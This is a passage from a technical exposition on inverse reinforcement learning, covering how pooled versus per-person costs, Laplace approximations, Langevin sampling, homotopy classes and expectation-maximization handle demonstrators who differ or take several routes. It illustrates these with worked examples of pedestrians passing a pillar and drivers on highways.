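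In a related result from economics, *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) reports that consumers with linear preferences and the same consumption history can be combined exactly into one representative consumer, whose weights are the average of theirs. That result averages utilities, whereas a maximum entropy fit uses only the choices, and the probability of a choice is an S-shaped function of the weight. The function is close to linear only near zero, so the average weight and the fitted weight agree for weak preferences and differ for strong ones.

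The defence fails when the fitted cost has to serve individuals. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the guarantee for feature matching: if the demonstrators share one reward that is linear in the features, a policy with the same expected features gets the same expected reward, even if the true weights are unknown. With several groups, the expected cost of the fitted model's behaviour to a member of group k is θₖᵀf̄, the average cost to that person of a trajectory from a randomly chosen demonstrator. A driver who prefers 20 m/s has an expected cost of 0.5 when she drives herself and 25.5 when a car samples its speed from the pooled model.

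Choosing the single best option for everybody is better than sampling, but it can still earn less reward than choosing for each user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows this for a choice between two options, where z is the probability that a given user prefers the first. A system that doesn't use the user's identity has an expected reward of at most max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), while one that does can reach E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never lower. For the evenly split drivers with weights of +1 and −1, these rewards are 0.5 and 0.73. They are equal if all users lean towards the same option, even if some prefer it more strongly than others. A pooled cost is therefore much safer for something like the risk of a collision, which nearly all drivers want to avoid, than for speed.

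### Pooled and personal costs in recorded behaviour

In practice, the loss from pooling depends on how much people differ. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on 100 vehicles recorded on US Highway 101, half of which changed lanes. They cut each vehicle's passage into 50 five-second pieces, using 35 to fit a cost and 15 to test it. For each piece, they generated about 30 candidate trajectories, each combining a lane with a target speed, and replaced the partition function with a sum over these candidates. The features covered speed, comfort, closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, and the braking that a manoeuvre forces on others.

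The personal version had separate weights for each driver, while the pooled version had one set fitted to 150 pieces from 20 vehicles. For each model, the researchers took the three most probable candidates and measured how far the closest one ended from the real vehicle's position after five seconds. They did this once with the surrounding traffic following its recorded paths unless the candidate got in its way, and once with a simple model forecasting the traffic.

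| Model | Error with recorded traffic | Error with forecast traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One cost per driver | 2.07 m | 2.32 m |
| One pooled cost | 2.68 m | 2.72 m |
| Standard rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m | not tested |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m | not tested |

Personal costs did better than the pooled cost (p < 0.001), but the pooled cost still achieved about four fifths of their improvement over constant velocity. Huang and colleagues found that most drivers gave a high weight to keeping the risk in front and behind low, and differed more on speed, comfort and consideration for others. The pooled cost also lost less accuracy when forecast traffic replaced recorded traffic, although it remained the less accurate of the two. However, when the researchers also used the forecasts for fitting, the pooled error rose to 3.16 m and the personal error only to 2.35 m.

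The experiment probably overstates the benefit of personal costs. Each vehicle took 50 to 70 seconds to cross the recorded stretch, so 50 five-second pieces from one vehicle must overlap heavily. A random split puts many of the same seconds into both fitting and testing, and a personal cost may reflect the traffic during that minute as well as the driver's preferences. A fairer test would fit the cost on one day and test it on another, which these recordings do not allow.

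When each driver has only a minute of data, a hierarchical model can be a compromise between fitting all drivers together and fitting each one separately. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) describes this approach for the parameters of a car-following formula. Each driver gets their own parameters, but the model assumes that all of them come from a common population distribution. This keeps individual differences while reducing the risk of overfitting.

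There is less evidence from walking, but it supports the same conclusion. *Inverse Optimal Control of Muscle Force Sharing During Pathological Gait* (2025) fitted costs for how two people, each with one partly paralysed leg, share force among their muscles, with a separate cost for each leg. All four fits gave no weight to the same seven candidate terms. But one person's cost for the healthier leg transferred only modestly to the other person and never matched the cost fitted to that person.

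### Reading the weights as values

Researchers often want to interpret the fitted weights, but pooling demonstrators can hide a small group. In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) sorted 10,080 highway vehicles by the share of time they spent at different levels of risk, which gave 7,776 normal drivers, 2,297 cautious ones and 7 aggressive ones. They fitted a reward to each group. The weight on longitudinal jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was −3.28 for normal drivers, −2.82 for cautious ones and +6.19 for aggressive ones. The positive weight would mean that aggressive drivers seek out jerky driving. Seven vehicles would barely change the average features of the whole set, so a pooled reward would show almost no trace of them.

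Weights fitted separately to each group can also be unreliable. The aggressive group's weights were fitted to seven vehicles. All three groups also had a negative weight on speed, which would suggest that drivers disliked going fast, yet the policies trained on these rewards peaked at about 40 m/s in simulation, against 35 m/s in the recordings. Separating the groups removes one source of error, but many costs still fit the same behaviour, so a single weight may mean little when read apart from the rest of its set.

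### When each person has more than one mode

Fitting a separate cost for each person helps only if the differences in the demonstrations are between people. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, Morales and Ferreri (2026) recorded ten pairs of people for 409 minutes as they talked while riding small electric vehicles side by side through office corridors. They fitted one cost to all the pairs and tested it by leaving out each pair in turn. Pooling across people worked well, with an average score of 0.898 on the left-out pairs and a worst score of 0.848, where 1 means the model ranked the driver's actual move first and 0.5 is chance.

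The averaging appeared in the distance between the vehicles. The drivers alternated between two formations, a staggered one about 0.65 m apart sideways and one side by side about 1.41 m apart. The fitted cost had only one preferred separation, and in simulation the planner that used it settled at about 1.16 m. The good ranking score did not reveal this because it measures whether the real move ranks near the top of the list, not whether the model reproduces both formations.

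Every pair switched formations every few seconds and spent between 38% and 60% of its time in the closer one, so a separate cost for each pair, with one preferred separation, would also have averaged the two formations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning* (2021) allows for variation within one person by learning a distribution of costs from a single driver's demonstrations.

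Morales and Ferreri consider the loss acceptable. The vehicles are meant to let people talk, which is easier side by side. With no obstacles in the corridor, the simulated pair held a formation suited to conversation 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 53% to 56% for the human drivers. No vehicle touched a wall or a cone in any of the 48 simulated runs, though hard safety rules outside the fitted cost also contributed to that. They write that the model would need a second formation and a rule for switching between the two to reproduce the drivers' alternation, and their data do not supply such a rule.

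## Can one cost with several optima explain several routes?

The cost that Morales and Ferreri fitted to their side-by-side riders had only one preferred separation, so it could not reproduce two formations. The maximum entropy model does not impose that limit, because it turns any cost into probabilities, and a cost with two low points gives a distribution with two peaks.

### Two valleys in one cost

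Take the pillar again, with walkers 1 m to either side and a spread of 0.1 m. Let x be a walker's position, positive on the right, and let the cost be

$$c(x) = 50\,(|x|-1)^2 + w\,L(x)$$

Here L(x) is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so w is the extra cost of going left. The first term has two minima of equal curvature, at +1 m and −1 m. Each minimum adds to the partition function Z an amount proportional to the exponential of minus the cost there. The choice of side therefore follows the same formula as the toll road choice, and 73% of walkers go right when w = 1. About 3 walkers in ten million hit the pillar.

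The first term expands to 50x² − 100|x| + 50, so the cost is a weighted sum of the features x², |x| and L, like the costs in the previous section. A fit with just x and x² can only produce a parabola, which gives the single Gaussian between the groups. Adding |x| is enough to put the peaks where people walked. The averaging came from the choice of features, not from the maximum entropy principle. An engineer can choose suitable features without knowing about this particular pillar, because a feature that grows as a walker gets closer to any obstacle gives the cost a ridge at every obstacle and a valley on each side.

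The share of people who take each route also depends on the width of its valley. If the passage on the right had more room, so that people there spread by 0.2 m instead of 0.1 m, its share would rise from 73% to 84% at the same minimum costs, because a wider range of positions there would be nearly as good as the best one. A 73/27 split therefore means a cost difference of 1 only if the two valleys have the same curvature.

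### The Laplace approximation

With suitable features, the remaining difficulty is computing Z, the integral over all possible trajectories. Levine and Koltun avoid this integral with a Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution near one point with a Gaussian that has the same slope and curvature there. They use rewards rather than costs, so the signs below are the reverse of theirs.

Let u collect all the actions of one demonstration, d numbers in total. The starting state is fixed and the dynamics are deterministic, so u determines the whole trajectory and its total cost c(u). The exact probability density is

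$$P(u) = \frac{e^{-c(u)}}{\int e^{-c(\tilde u)}\,d\tilde u}$$

The approximation expands the cost of any other action sequence ũ to second order around the demonstration:

$$c(\tilde u) \approx c(u) + g^\top(\tilde u-u) + \tfrac12(\tilde u-u)^\top H(\tilde u-u)$$

The gradient g holds the slope of the cost at the demonstration, and the Hessian H holds its second derivatives, that is, its curvature. Putting this expansion into the integral produces a factor e^(−c(u)) in the denominator, which cancels the numerator. What remains is a Gaussian integral with a known value:

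$$\int e^{-g^\top\delta-\frac12\delta^\top H\delta}\,d\delta = (2\pi)^{d/2}\,|H|^{-1/2}\,e^{\frac12 g^\top H^{-1}g}$$

The approximate log-likelihood of the demonstration is therefore

$$\ln P(u) \approx -\tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1}g + \tfrac12\ln|H| - \tfrac d2\ln 2\pi$$

The first term measures how far the demonstration lies above the floor of its valley, and it is zero on the floor. The second term is larger for steeper valleys. It also rules out the cost that is zero everywhere, since the logarithm of |H| falls without limit as the curvature goes to zero. To fit a cost, one adjusts the weights to maximize the sum of this expression over the demonstrations.

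Changing an early action changes every later state, so computing g and H requires propagating the derivatives of the cost back through the dynamics. A direct solution takes time proportional to the cube of the trajectory's length. Levine and Koltun make the time proportional to the length by treating the dynamics as linear around each demonstration. In simulations, the quality of the learned reward hardly fell as links were added to a robot arm, whereas a maximum entropy method that divides the states into a grid became impractical beyond two links.

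The formula also requires each demonstration to lie in a valley of the cost, because the logarithm is undefined on a ridge. The initial weights often violate this requirement, so Levine and Koltun add an artificial bowl-shaped cost around each demonstration and shrink its weight to zero during the fit.

For a quadratic cost, the expansion is exact. With c(x) = (λ/2)(x − m)², a demonstration at xᵢ has g = λ(xᵢ − m) and H = λ, and the log-likelihood becomes

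$$-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x_i-m)^2 + \tfrac12\ln\lambda - \tfrac12\ln 2\pi$$

This is the exact Gaussian log-density, so the fit returns the single Gaussian with its peak inside the pillar. The error again comes from the parabola. If |x| is included as a feature, the same method finds both valleys, at the right distance from the pillar and with the right width, because it examines the cost separately around each demonstration.

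### The missing preference

The cancelled factor e^(−c(u)) held the level of the cost at the demonstration. Without it, the approximation depends only on how the cost changes nearby. The side term w·L(x) is constant around every recorded walker, so it adds nothing to g and nothing to H. For demonstrations that split 73/27, the average log-likelihoods per walker are:

| Extra cost of going left, w | Exact | Laplace |
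|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 5 | −0.47 | 0.88 |

The exact likelihood peaks at w = 1, and with 100 walkers the estimate has a standard error of about 0.23. The Laplace likelihood is the same for every w, so fitting with it gives no information about which side people prefer. An optimiser leaves the weight at its starting value, and a penalty on large weights would pull it to zero. A robot that minimises the resulting cost passes the pillar safely, but may do so on the side most people avoid.

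The Laplace values are also higher than the exact ones because the approximation includes only each demonstration's own valley in Z. With two valleys, the approximate density therefore integrates to 2 instead of 1. Adding a third, equally good valley that nobody used would lower the exact figure in the row for w = 0 by 0.41 and leave the Laplace figure unchanged.

In practice, few features are perfectly flat around the demonstrations. Suppose the preference is a slope, −0.5x, which also raises the cost of the left route 1 unit above that of the right. This slope shifts both minima 5 mm to the right. The Laplace fit can recover the preference from that shift, but the walkers sway by 10 cm, so with 100 walkers the standard error of the cost difference is 2.25. Matching the precision of counting how many walkers took each route would require about 100 times as many demonstrations.

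Score matching has the same gap. It fits a distribution without computing Z by comparing the slopes of the model's log-density with those of the data. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) explains that the slope between two groups of data determines their relative size, but few or no samples fall there. *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (2022) gives an example in which two mixtures have the same two Gaussians in different proportions, and the measured mismatch between the mixtures goes to zero as the Gaussians move apart. Adding curvature does not help, according to *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026). This agrees with the Laplace case, where the likelihood uses both slope and curvature.

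As a workaround, *Learning deep kernels* suggests clustering the data, fitting each cluster separately and weighting it by its number of samples. At the pillar, this amounts to adding ln(73/27) = 0.99 to the cost of the left-hand route. The correction holds only for this pillar, so it doesn't predict the split at one where the left-hand route is longer.

### When ignoring the split is an advantage

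Under the exact likelihood, the choice of route counts as evidence of a preference. This is a mistake if people took one route because they had not thought of the other. Levine and Koltun designed their method for such cases, such as a skilled driver who takes an unnecessarily long route. Fitting his drives with the exact likelihood would require a cost that favors the longer route.

They tested the idea on simulated movement across a plane whose reward had a peak in the middle and four pits around it. Some examples were the best possible paths, and others were local optima found by optimising the actions from a random starting guess. They measured how much true reward a planner lost by following the learned reward. With locally optimal examples, their method converged on the right behaviour, while the grid-based maximum entropy method did not, however many examples it had. Errors from the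 grid account for part of the difference.

The method could learn the whole reward from local shapes because its features were 25 overlapping bumps that the experimenters had spread evenly over the plane. A feature that is flat along one path slopes along another, so its weight can still be determined. No second path provides such evidence for the side term at the pillar.

Whether to count the split between routes as evidence of preference therefore depends on the demonstrators. Pedestrians who see both sides of a pillar probably reveal something about their preferences when they choose one, but a driver who knows only one way home reveals little by taking it. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method does not use global optimality when it is present, and that methods that do can learn more from each example.

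### Putting the valleys back into the partition function

The most direct repair keeps the Gaussians but places one at each minimum of the cost instead of one at each demonstration:

$$Z \approx \sum_k e^{-c(u_k)}\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|H_k|^{-1/2}$$

Here u_k is the minimum of valley k and H_k is the curvature there. The levels c(u_k) no longer cancel, and at the pillar the formula gives w = 1. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026), a statistics paper, studies approximations with one Gaussian per local minimum. It favors including all the minima, even those that stop mattering as the data grow, because this approximates the true distribution better when data are limited. This is difficult in inverse optimal control because the minima move whenever the weights change, so a program has to find them again at each step of the fit.

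Much recent work uses sums of this kind for planning, where the cost is already known. *Pareto-Optimal Entropy-Regularized Trajectory Optimization* (2026) gives each valley its own Gaussian and its own local partition factor, which sets how often the controller samples from that valley. *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) sums the exponentials of several local approximations, one around each candidate trajectory.

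A simpler approach is to sum over a list of candidate trajectories, as Huang and colleagues did for drivers and Wang and colleagues for highway vehicles. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) weights each trajectory in the list, so that a small list can represent the whole space of trajectories.

The weighting matters. If someone uses the 73 right-hand and 27 left-hand walks themselves as the list and counts each once, the model already predicts 27% on the left when w = 0, and the fit stops there. The preference has moved from the cost into the list. Importance sampling corrects for this by dividing each term by the probability q(τ) with which the sampler produces that trajectory. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this estimate, which for M samples is

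$$Z \approx \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-c(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Even a single Gaussian can serve as q if it is wide enough. The poorly fitting Gaussian from earlier covers both valleys, and 29% of its samples land close to one of the two lanes. For a walk past ten such pillars, with an independent sample at each, only about 4 in a million sampled walks would be useful.

Shrinking the list can bring the averaging back. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the weighted-list method to people's arm movements and keeps only the most recently generated trajectory, because this made the fit converge faster. The algorithm decides whether to accept a step by measuring the average squared distance from that trajectory to all the demonstrations. This would give sensible results when people reach for the same target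 in similar ways, but if half the demonstrators walk around each side of a pillar, the distance is smallest for a path straight into it.

In a robot experiment in *Joint Flow Trajectory Optimization For Feasible Robot Motion Generation from Video Demonstrations* (2025), demonstrators moved a tape measure past an obstacle, sometimes in front of it and sometimes behind. Minimising such a distance to all the demonstrations gave a path that headed towards the obstacle and bent upwards to compensate, which none of the demonstrators had done.

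### Sampling with Langevin dynamics

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, call the accuracy of the Laplace approximation questionable for complex costs and draw samples from the model instead. They start from some sequence of actions and change it repeatedly by a small step downhill on the cost plus some random noise:

$$u_{s+1} = u_s - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\nabla c(u_s) + \delta z_s$$

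Here δ is the step size and z_s is fresh Gaussian noise. After enough steps, the sequences follow the model's distribution. The fit compares their features with those of the demonstrations, adjusts the weights and samples again. This works for neural-network costs as well as weighted sums of features. The experiments used 64 steps per sample on highway driving data, including 96,512 five-second trajectories from US Highway 101.

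Langevin sampling has several modes in principle, but a chain of samples has to climb over the ridge to get from one to another. At the pillar the ridge is 50 units high. The model's density on top is about 10²² times lower than in the valley, so a chain practically never crosses. The fit then depends on where the chains start. Each step changes w in proportion to the left-hand share among the samples minus the 27% among the demonstrations, with these results:

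| Starting point of the chains | Share of samples on the left | What happens to w |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded walks | 27% | Stays at its initial value |
| Heading straight at the pillar | about 50% | Rises without limit |
| All on the right | 0% | Falls without limit |
| Irrelevant, because chains cross freely | 1/(1 + eʷ) | Settles at 1 |

*Sampling Multimodal Distributions with the Vanilla Score* (2023) shows that starting the sampler at data points lets a model fitted by score matching generate samples from a mixture that the model alone gets wrong. The starting points supply the mixture's proportions. This doesn't help with learning a cost, because the cost itself still doesn't encode the preference between routes.

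Running the chain for longer may not help either. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) ran Langevin sampling on two well-separated Gaussians for a time of 100,000 and still got the wrong share for each, while diffusion sampling got the shares right. The problem may be milder on roads, where the ridges can be much lower than at a pillar because a car can stop halfway through a lane change without a large penalty.

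Xu and colleagues also train a second network that proposes starting points and learns from where the chains end up. They say good starting points shorten the sampling and help find the best modes of the cost. If the network proposes both routes, the chains can sample both, but the network still determines how often each route is sampled unless the chains can cross between routes.

### When the sampler has one mode

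In the third row of the table, all the samples are on the right, so Z includes no left-hand walks. Lowering the cost of the left then improves the fit to the 27 people who went left and doesn't worsen the fit to the others. The cost of the left therefore falls indefinitely, even though most people avoid that side.

A common precaution is to retrain the sampler on the current cost. Once the left has the lower cost, a single-mode sampler moves there. All the samples are then on the left, and w rises until the sampler moves back. The weight then hovers around 0, where the two sides have equal cost, instead of settling at 1.

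The same happens if the program replaces the samples with the lowest-cost trajectory, which Xu and colleagues offer as a convenient approximation. They show that at convergence the features of the best trajectories equal the demonstrators' features on average. But a single walk is either on the left or on the right, so it cannot be 27% on the left. They justify the variant by saying that variation between people doesn't matter if the aim is a cost that produces good behaviour, though they still regard sampling as more principled.

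When the cost is known, samplers with one mode can be compared directly with samplers with several. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) draws random control sequences, weights each by the exponential of minus its cost, and centres the next round on the weighted average. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation--Maximization* (2026) compares the usual single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians at an obstacle that grows over time. By iteration 10 the single Gaussian had collapsed to turning right, while the mixture still had both turns. At iteration 14 the larger obstacle gave the right turn a higher cost than the left, and the mixture could shift its weight to the left turn.

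*Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a survey, describes a worse failure in which the controller averages the two turns and steers into the obstacle. According to the survey, MPPI computes its best Gaussian in one round of sampling and averaging, whereas methods that keep several modes need repeated updates, which take longer and can be numerically unstable.

### One chain for each way round

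A program that cannot get its samples over a ridge can start a separate chain in each valley and then learn how much weight each valley deserves. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues did this for pedestrians in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The valleys are homotopy classes, and the unit of data is a composite trajectory, which holds the paths of everyone in the encounter. Two composite trajectories belong to different classes if someone passes an obstacle on the other side, or if two people pass each other on the other side. The probability of a composite trajectory x in class ψ is

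$$p(x) = P(\psi)\,p_\psi(x), \qquad p_\psi(x)\propto e^{-\theta^\top f(x)}, \qquad P(\psi)\propto e^{-\theta_{\text{hom}}^\top f_{\text{hom}}(\psi)}$$

The features f describe how people move: travel time, acceleration, speed, and closeness to obstacles and to each other. Their weights θ are the same in every class. The features f_hom describe the class itself. They record on which side people pass each other, whether someone walks through the middle of a group, and the lowest cost of any trajectory in the class.

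The fit matches the averages of both kinds of feature. To fit θ, Kretzschmar and colleagues sample trajectories within each class by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the trajectory like a ball on the cost surface, gives it a random push, follows its roll for a few steps, then accepts or rejects the new position. Each chain starts from the lowest-cost trajectory in its class and has no ridge to cross. To fit θ_hom, the algorithm compares how often people chose each class with the model's prediction. With a single feature for the side of the pillar, the fit would give that feature a weight of about 1 and remove the blind spot.

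The formula is more flexible than one cost with several optima. Under a single cost, the probability of a class follows from the cost of its trajectories. Here the weight on that cost is free, so the model can represent people who are careful about their distance from an obstacle but don't much care which way round they go. The model also learns the class features separately, so it can apply a preference in new places, which it could not do from a count of walkers alone.

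The same group's 2012 version shows why sampling within the classes matters, because it represented each class only by its lowest-cost trajectory. Real walkers sway and hesitate, so their average acceleration is higher than that of a lowest-cost trajectory, and the fit could match it only by giving weight to high-cost routes. At the pillar, the walkers' average squared distance from their lane is 0.01 m². If each lane is a single path with a distance of zero, and a third route has a squared distance of 1 m², the fit assigns 1% of walkers to a route that nobody took. Kretzschmar and colleagues report this effect in their comparison, where the older method favoured highly unlikely classes.

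### What the pedestrian experiments measured

Kretzschmar and colleagues used two sets of recordings. The first has 81 composite trajectories of four people who spent an hour walking between numbered places in a room of about 11 by 8 m. They had to read and memorise newspaper articles on the way, which distracted them from the walking, and they all moved on at a signal. The second set, from another group, covers 12 minutes at a hotel entrance and has 71 composite trajectories with three to five pedestrians each.

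In five-fold cross-validation, their model predicted positions up to four seconds ahead more accurately than the 2012 version and two standard models of pedestrian movement. It also matched the average features better, though they note that this comparison favours their method because the others do not optimise for matching those features.

They then showed ten people 40 animated trajectories each and asked whether a human or an algorithm had produced them. The viewers judged 79% of the real recordings to be human, along with 68% of the new model's trajectories, 40% of the 2012 version's and 35% of those from the social forces model, which describes pedestrians as if attracting and repelling forces moved them. The difference between the new model and the other two was statistically significant. The panel was small, though, and the test measures whether the motion looks natural, so a model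 could pass it with the wrong proportion of people on each side.

The group also put the model in control of a robot in simulation, using recordings of two people who had made way for a third person in a hallway. The robot took the third person's place. They compared the model with A\*, a standard path-planning algorithm, which assumed that pedestrians would keep their current speed and direction. It planned with a minimum distance from people of either 0.2 m or 0.8 m. The figures are averages over ten scenes.

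| Controller | Smallest distance to a person | Average speed | Time steps with no path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homotopy-class model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| A\*, planned distance 0.2 m | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| A\*, planned distance 0.8 m | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The comparison favors the learned model, since the recorded pedestrians had already stepped aside for somebody and the model expects people to cooperate. The group also tested a robotic wheelchair among real people, who might not cooperate. In one run, a pedestrian insisted on the side that the robot had planned to take, and the robot switched to the other. It could switch because it keeps a candidate trajectory for each relevant class and replans five times a second.

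While driving, the robot follows the lowest-cost trajectory in the most probable class, because sampling from the distribution would take too long. As with Bishop's networks, choosing the best component avoids averaging two good routes.

### How many classes there are

The number of classes grows exponentially with the number of people and obstacles. Four people form six pairs, and if each pair can pass on either side, there are up to 64 combinations, not counting obstacles. Eight people form 28 pairs, which gives up to 268 million combinations.

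The actual number can be smaller, because some choices determine others. *Denoising Multirobot Trajectories* (2026) has two robots swap places across a circle with an obstacle in the middle. This gives six classes, rather than the eight that three independent two-way choices would give. If both robots pass the obstacle on the same side, they can pass each other in two ways, but if they pass it on opposite sides, they can pass each other in only one. In 100 runs from different starting guesses, both the paper's diffusion-based planner and a conventional optimiser found all six. With eight robots there were many more classes.

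Kretzschmar and colleagues deal with the growth by leaving out most classes. They turn the floor plan into a graph of the lines that run midway between obstacles, in which each simple path from start to goal corresponds to one class. The graph grows only in proportion to the number of obstacles, and they take the few shortest paths through it for each person. They consider both ways for two people to pass only if the two come close to each other. Leaving out the other paths is reasonable when long detours are rare. If people do use a route that the program has left out, its cost diverges, as it did for the left-hand route above.

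The idea also works for highway driving, where the separate decisions are to change lanes or stay. Kuderer (2015) applied it there in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation* and learned individual driving styles from demonstrations.

Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020) object in *Diversity in Action* that the pedestrian model treats everybody in an encounter as if one brain controlled them, with instant communication and a common cost. They call this view overly altruistic. Kretzschmar and colleagues themselves exclude evacuations, where people compete. Muench and colleagues give each of two agents its own reward and extend the Laplace approximation to the pair. But they expand around one reference trajectory per agent, so each agent's policy is a single Gaussian at every step, and the reference has to determine whether the agent goes left or right.

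## How does expectation-maximization recover several costs from unlabelled demonstrations?

One cost with several valleys can explain why people with the same preferences take different routes. If people have different preferences, each group needs its own cost. If the demonstrations were labelled by group, one could fit a cost to each group separately. Without labels the problem is circular, because the groups determine the costs and the costs are the best evidence of the groups. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts from a guess and then improves the groups and the costs in turn. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) derived an EM algorithm for this problem in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, and Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) credit them in *LiMIIRL* with being the first to do so.

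### The mixture likelihood and the two steps

Suppose there are K costs, and cost k produces a share πₖ of the demonstrations. Under the maximum entropy model, the probability of a trajectory is

$$P(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k P_k(\tau), \qquad P_k(\tau) = \frac{e^{-c_k(\tau)}}{Z_k}$$

Each cost has its own partition function Zₖ. The log-likelihood of N demonstrations is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k P_k(\tau_i)$$

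The sum inside the logarithm ties all the costs together, so they cannot be fitted one at a time. EM works with a lower bound that separates them. Take any non-negative numbers r_ik that add up to one over k for each demonstration i. Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, gives

$$\ell \;\ge\; \sum_{i,k} r_{ik}\ln\frac{\pi_k P_k(\tau_i)}{r_{ik}}$$

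The two sides are equal when

$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k P_k(\tau_i)}{\sum_{j}\pi_j P_j(\tau_i)}$$

The responsibility r_ik is the probability that component k produced demonstration i, given the current costs and shares. The E-step computes these responsibilities using Bayes' rule.

The M-step holds the responsibilities fixed and raises the bound by changing everything else. The shares and costs now appear in separate terms. The best share for component k is its average responsibility, Nₖ/N, where Nₖ = Σᵢ r_ik. The best cost for component k maximises

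$$\sum_i r_{ik}\ln P_k(\tau_i) = -\sum_i r_{ik}\,c_k(\tau_i) - N_k\ln Z_k$$

This is an ordinary inverse optimal control problem in which demonstration i counts r_ik times. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the fit ends when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_k}[f] = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i r_{ik} f(\tau_i)$$

With expectation-maximization, each cost has to match only the average features of the demonstrations that probably belong to it, whereas a single pooled cost has to match the average over all demonstrations.

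The E-step makes the bound equal to the likelihood and the M-step raises the bound, so the likelihood never falls from one iteration to the next. This is still true in generalized EM, where the M-step only improves the costs without finding the best ones. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) uses generalized EM because each exact fit would take a lot of computation.

The derivation assumes that each demonstration follows one cost from start to finish. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) drops that assumption by computing responsibilities for each step instead of each trajectory.

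### One iteration with four drivers

Suppose four drivers keep gaps of 1.0, 1.2, 3.0 and 3.4 m from the car in front in slow traffic. The model has two costs of the form c(x) = 2(x − m)², each with its own centre m, which correspond to Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Only the centres and the share of drivers following each cost are unknown. The starting guess is centres of 1.5 m and 2.5 m with equal shares.

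The two costs have the same curvature, so their partition functions are equal and cancel in Bayes' rule. For a driver at 1.0 m, the first cost is 0.5 and the second is 4.5. The responsibility of the first component is therefore 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982. The same calculation gives the responsibilities for the other drivers.

| Gap | Responsibility of the first component, iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|
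| 1.0 m | 0.982 | 0.9999 |
| 1.2 m | 0.961 | 0.9995 |
| 3.0 m | 0.018 | 0.0009 |
| 3.4 m | 0.004 | 0.00003 |

The M-step moves each component's centre to the average gap, weighted by these responsibilities. For the first component, the weighted gaps add up to 2.20 and the weights to 1.96, which gives 1.12 m. The second component moves to 3.14 m, and its share rises to 51%. After another iteration the centres are 1.10 and 3.20 m, the averages of the two pairs, and they hardly move in later iterations.

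A single cost fitted to the same drivers has its minimum at 2.15 m, a gap that none of them kept. Even with its spread widened to 1.06 m, the log-likelihood of the four recordings is −5.92. EM raises the log-likelihood of the mixture from −6.40 at the starting guess to −3.89 after one iteration and −3.88 after two. Four drivers are too few to prove that there are two kinds of driver, but the example shows how quickly EM separates groups that lie far apart.

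### The puddle grid and the simulated highway

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used rewards instead of costs, and fitted them using maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. For each candidate reward, the method computes the expected reward from taking a given action in a given state and continuing from there. Under the model, the demonstrator chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of half that value. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so the E-step is a simple multiplication.

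Their first test of EM used a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. One simulated expert walked to the goal and avoided the puddles, while the other ignored them. The first expert provided 5 trajectories and the second provided 7. The experimenters set the number of clusters to 5 to leave some flexibility and ran EM for 10 iterations. After the first iteration, EM assigned a high probability of coming from the first expert to a path that avoided the puddles, and a very low one to one of the second expert's paths. Another of the second expert's paths got a probability of 0.3, which is sensible because someone who ignores puddles will sometimes miss them by chance.

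Of the five clusters, two had distinct policies and the other three were copies. Copies don't lower the likelihood, because two identical components, each with half the weight, describe the same distribution as one component with all of it. But they make the output harder to interpret, and the experimenters identified the two experts by hand. The experimenters report that EM put the unambiguous trajectories in the right clusters and divided the ambiguous ones between several.

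The second test was a simulated three-lane highway with an off-road lane on each side. The driver could steer left, steer right or stay in lane, and the features recorded speed, collisions and driving off the road. One person acted out four styles:

| Style | Other cars | Off-road lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Avoids them | Avoids them |
| Student | Avoids them | Does not mind them |
| Demolition | Hits every one | Avoids them |
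| Nasty | Hits every one | Does not mind them |

EM sorted recordings of ten seconds to two minutes into six clusters. The program then received a new recording in the Student style and had to drive so as to score highly under the Student's reward. EM did much better than two simpler approaches, one that learned from the new recording alone and one that pooled it with all the earlier recordings as if they came from a single driver.

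The new recording alone contains little data. The pool contains plenty, but half of the driving styles seek collisions and half avoid them, so with similar amounts of each, a single reward would make collisions look nearly irrelevant. EM learns what kinds of driver exist from the earlier recordings, so it needs the new one only to identify which kind this driver is.

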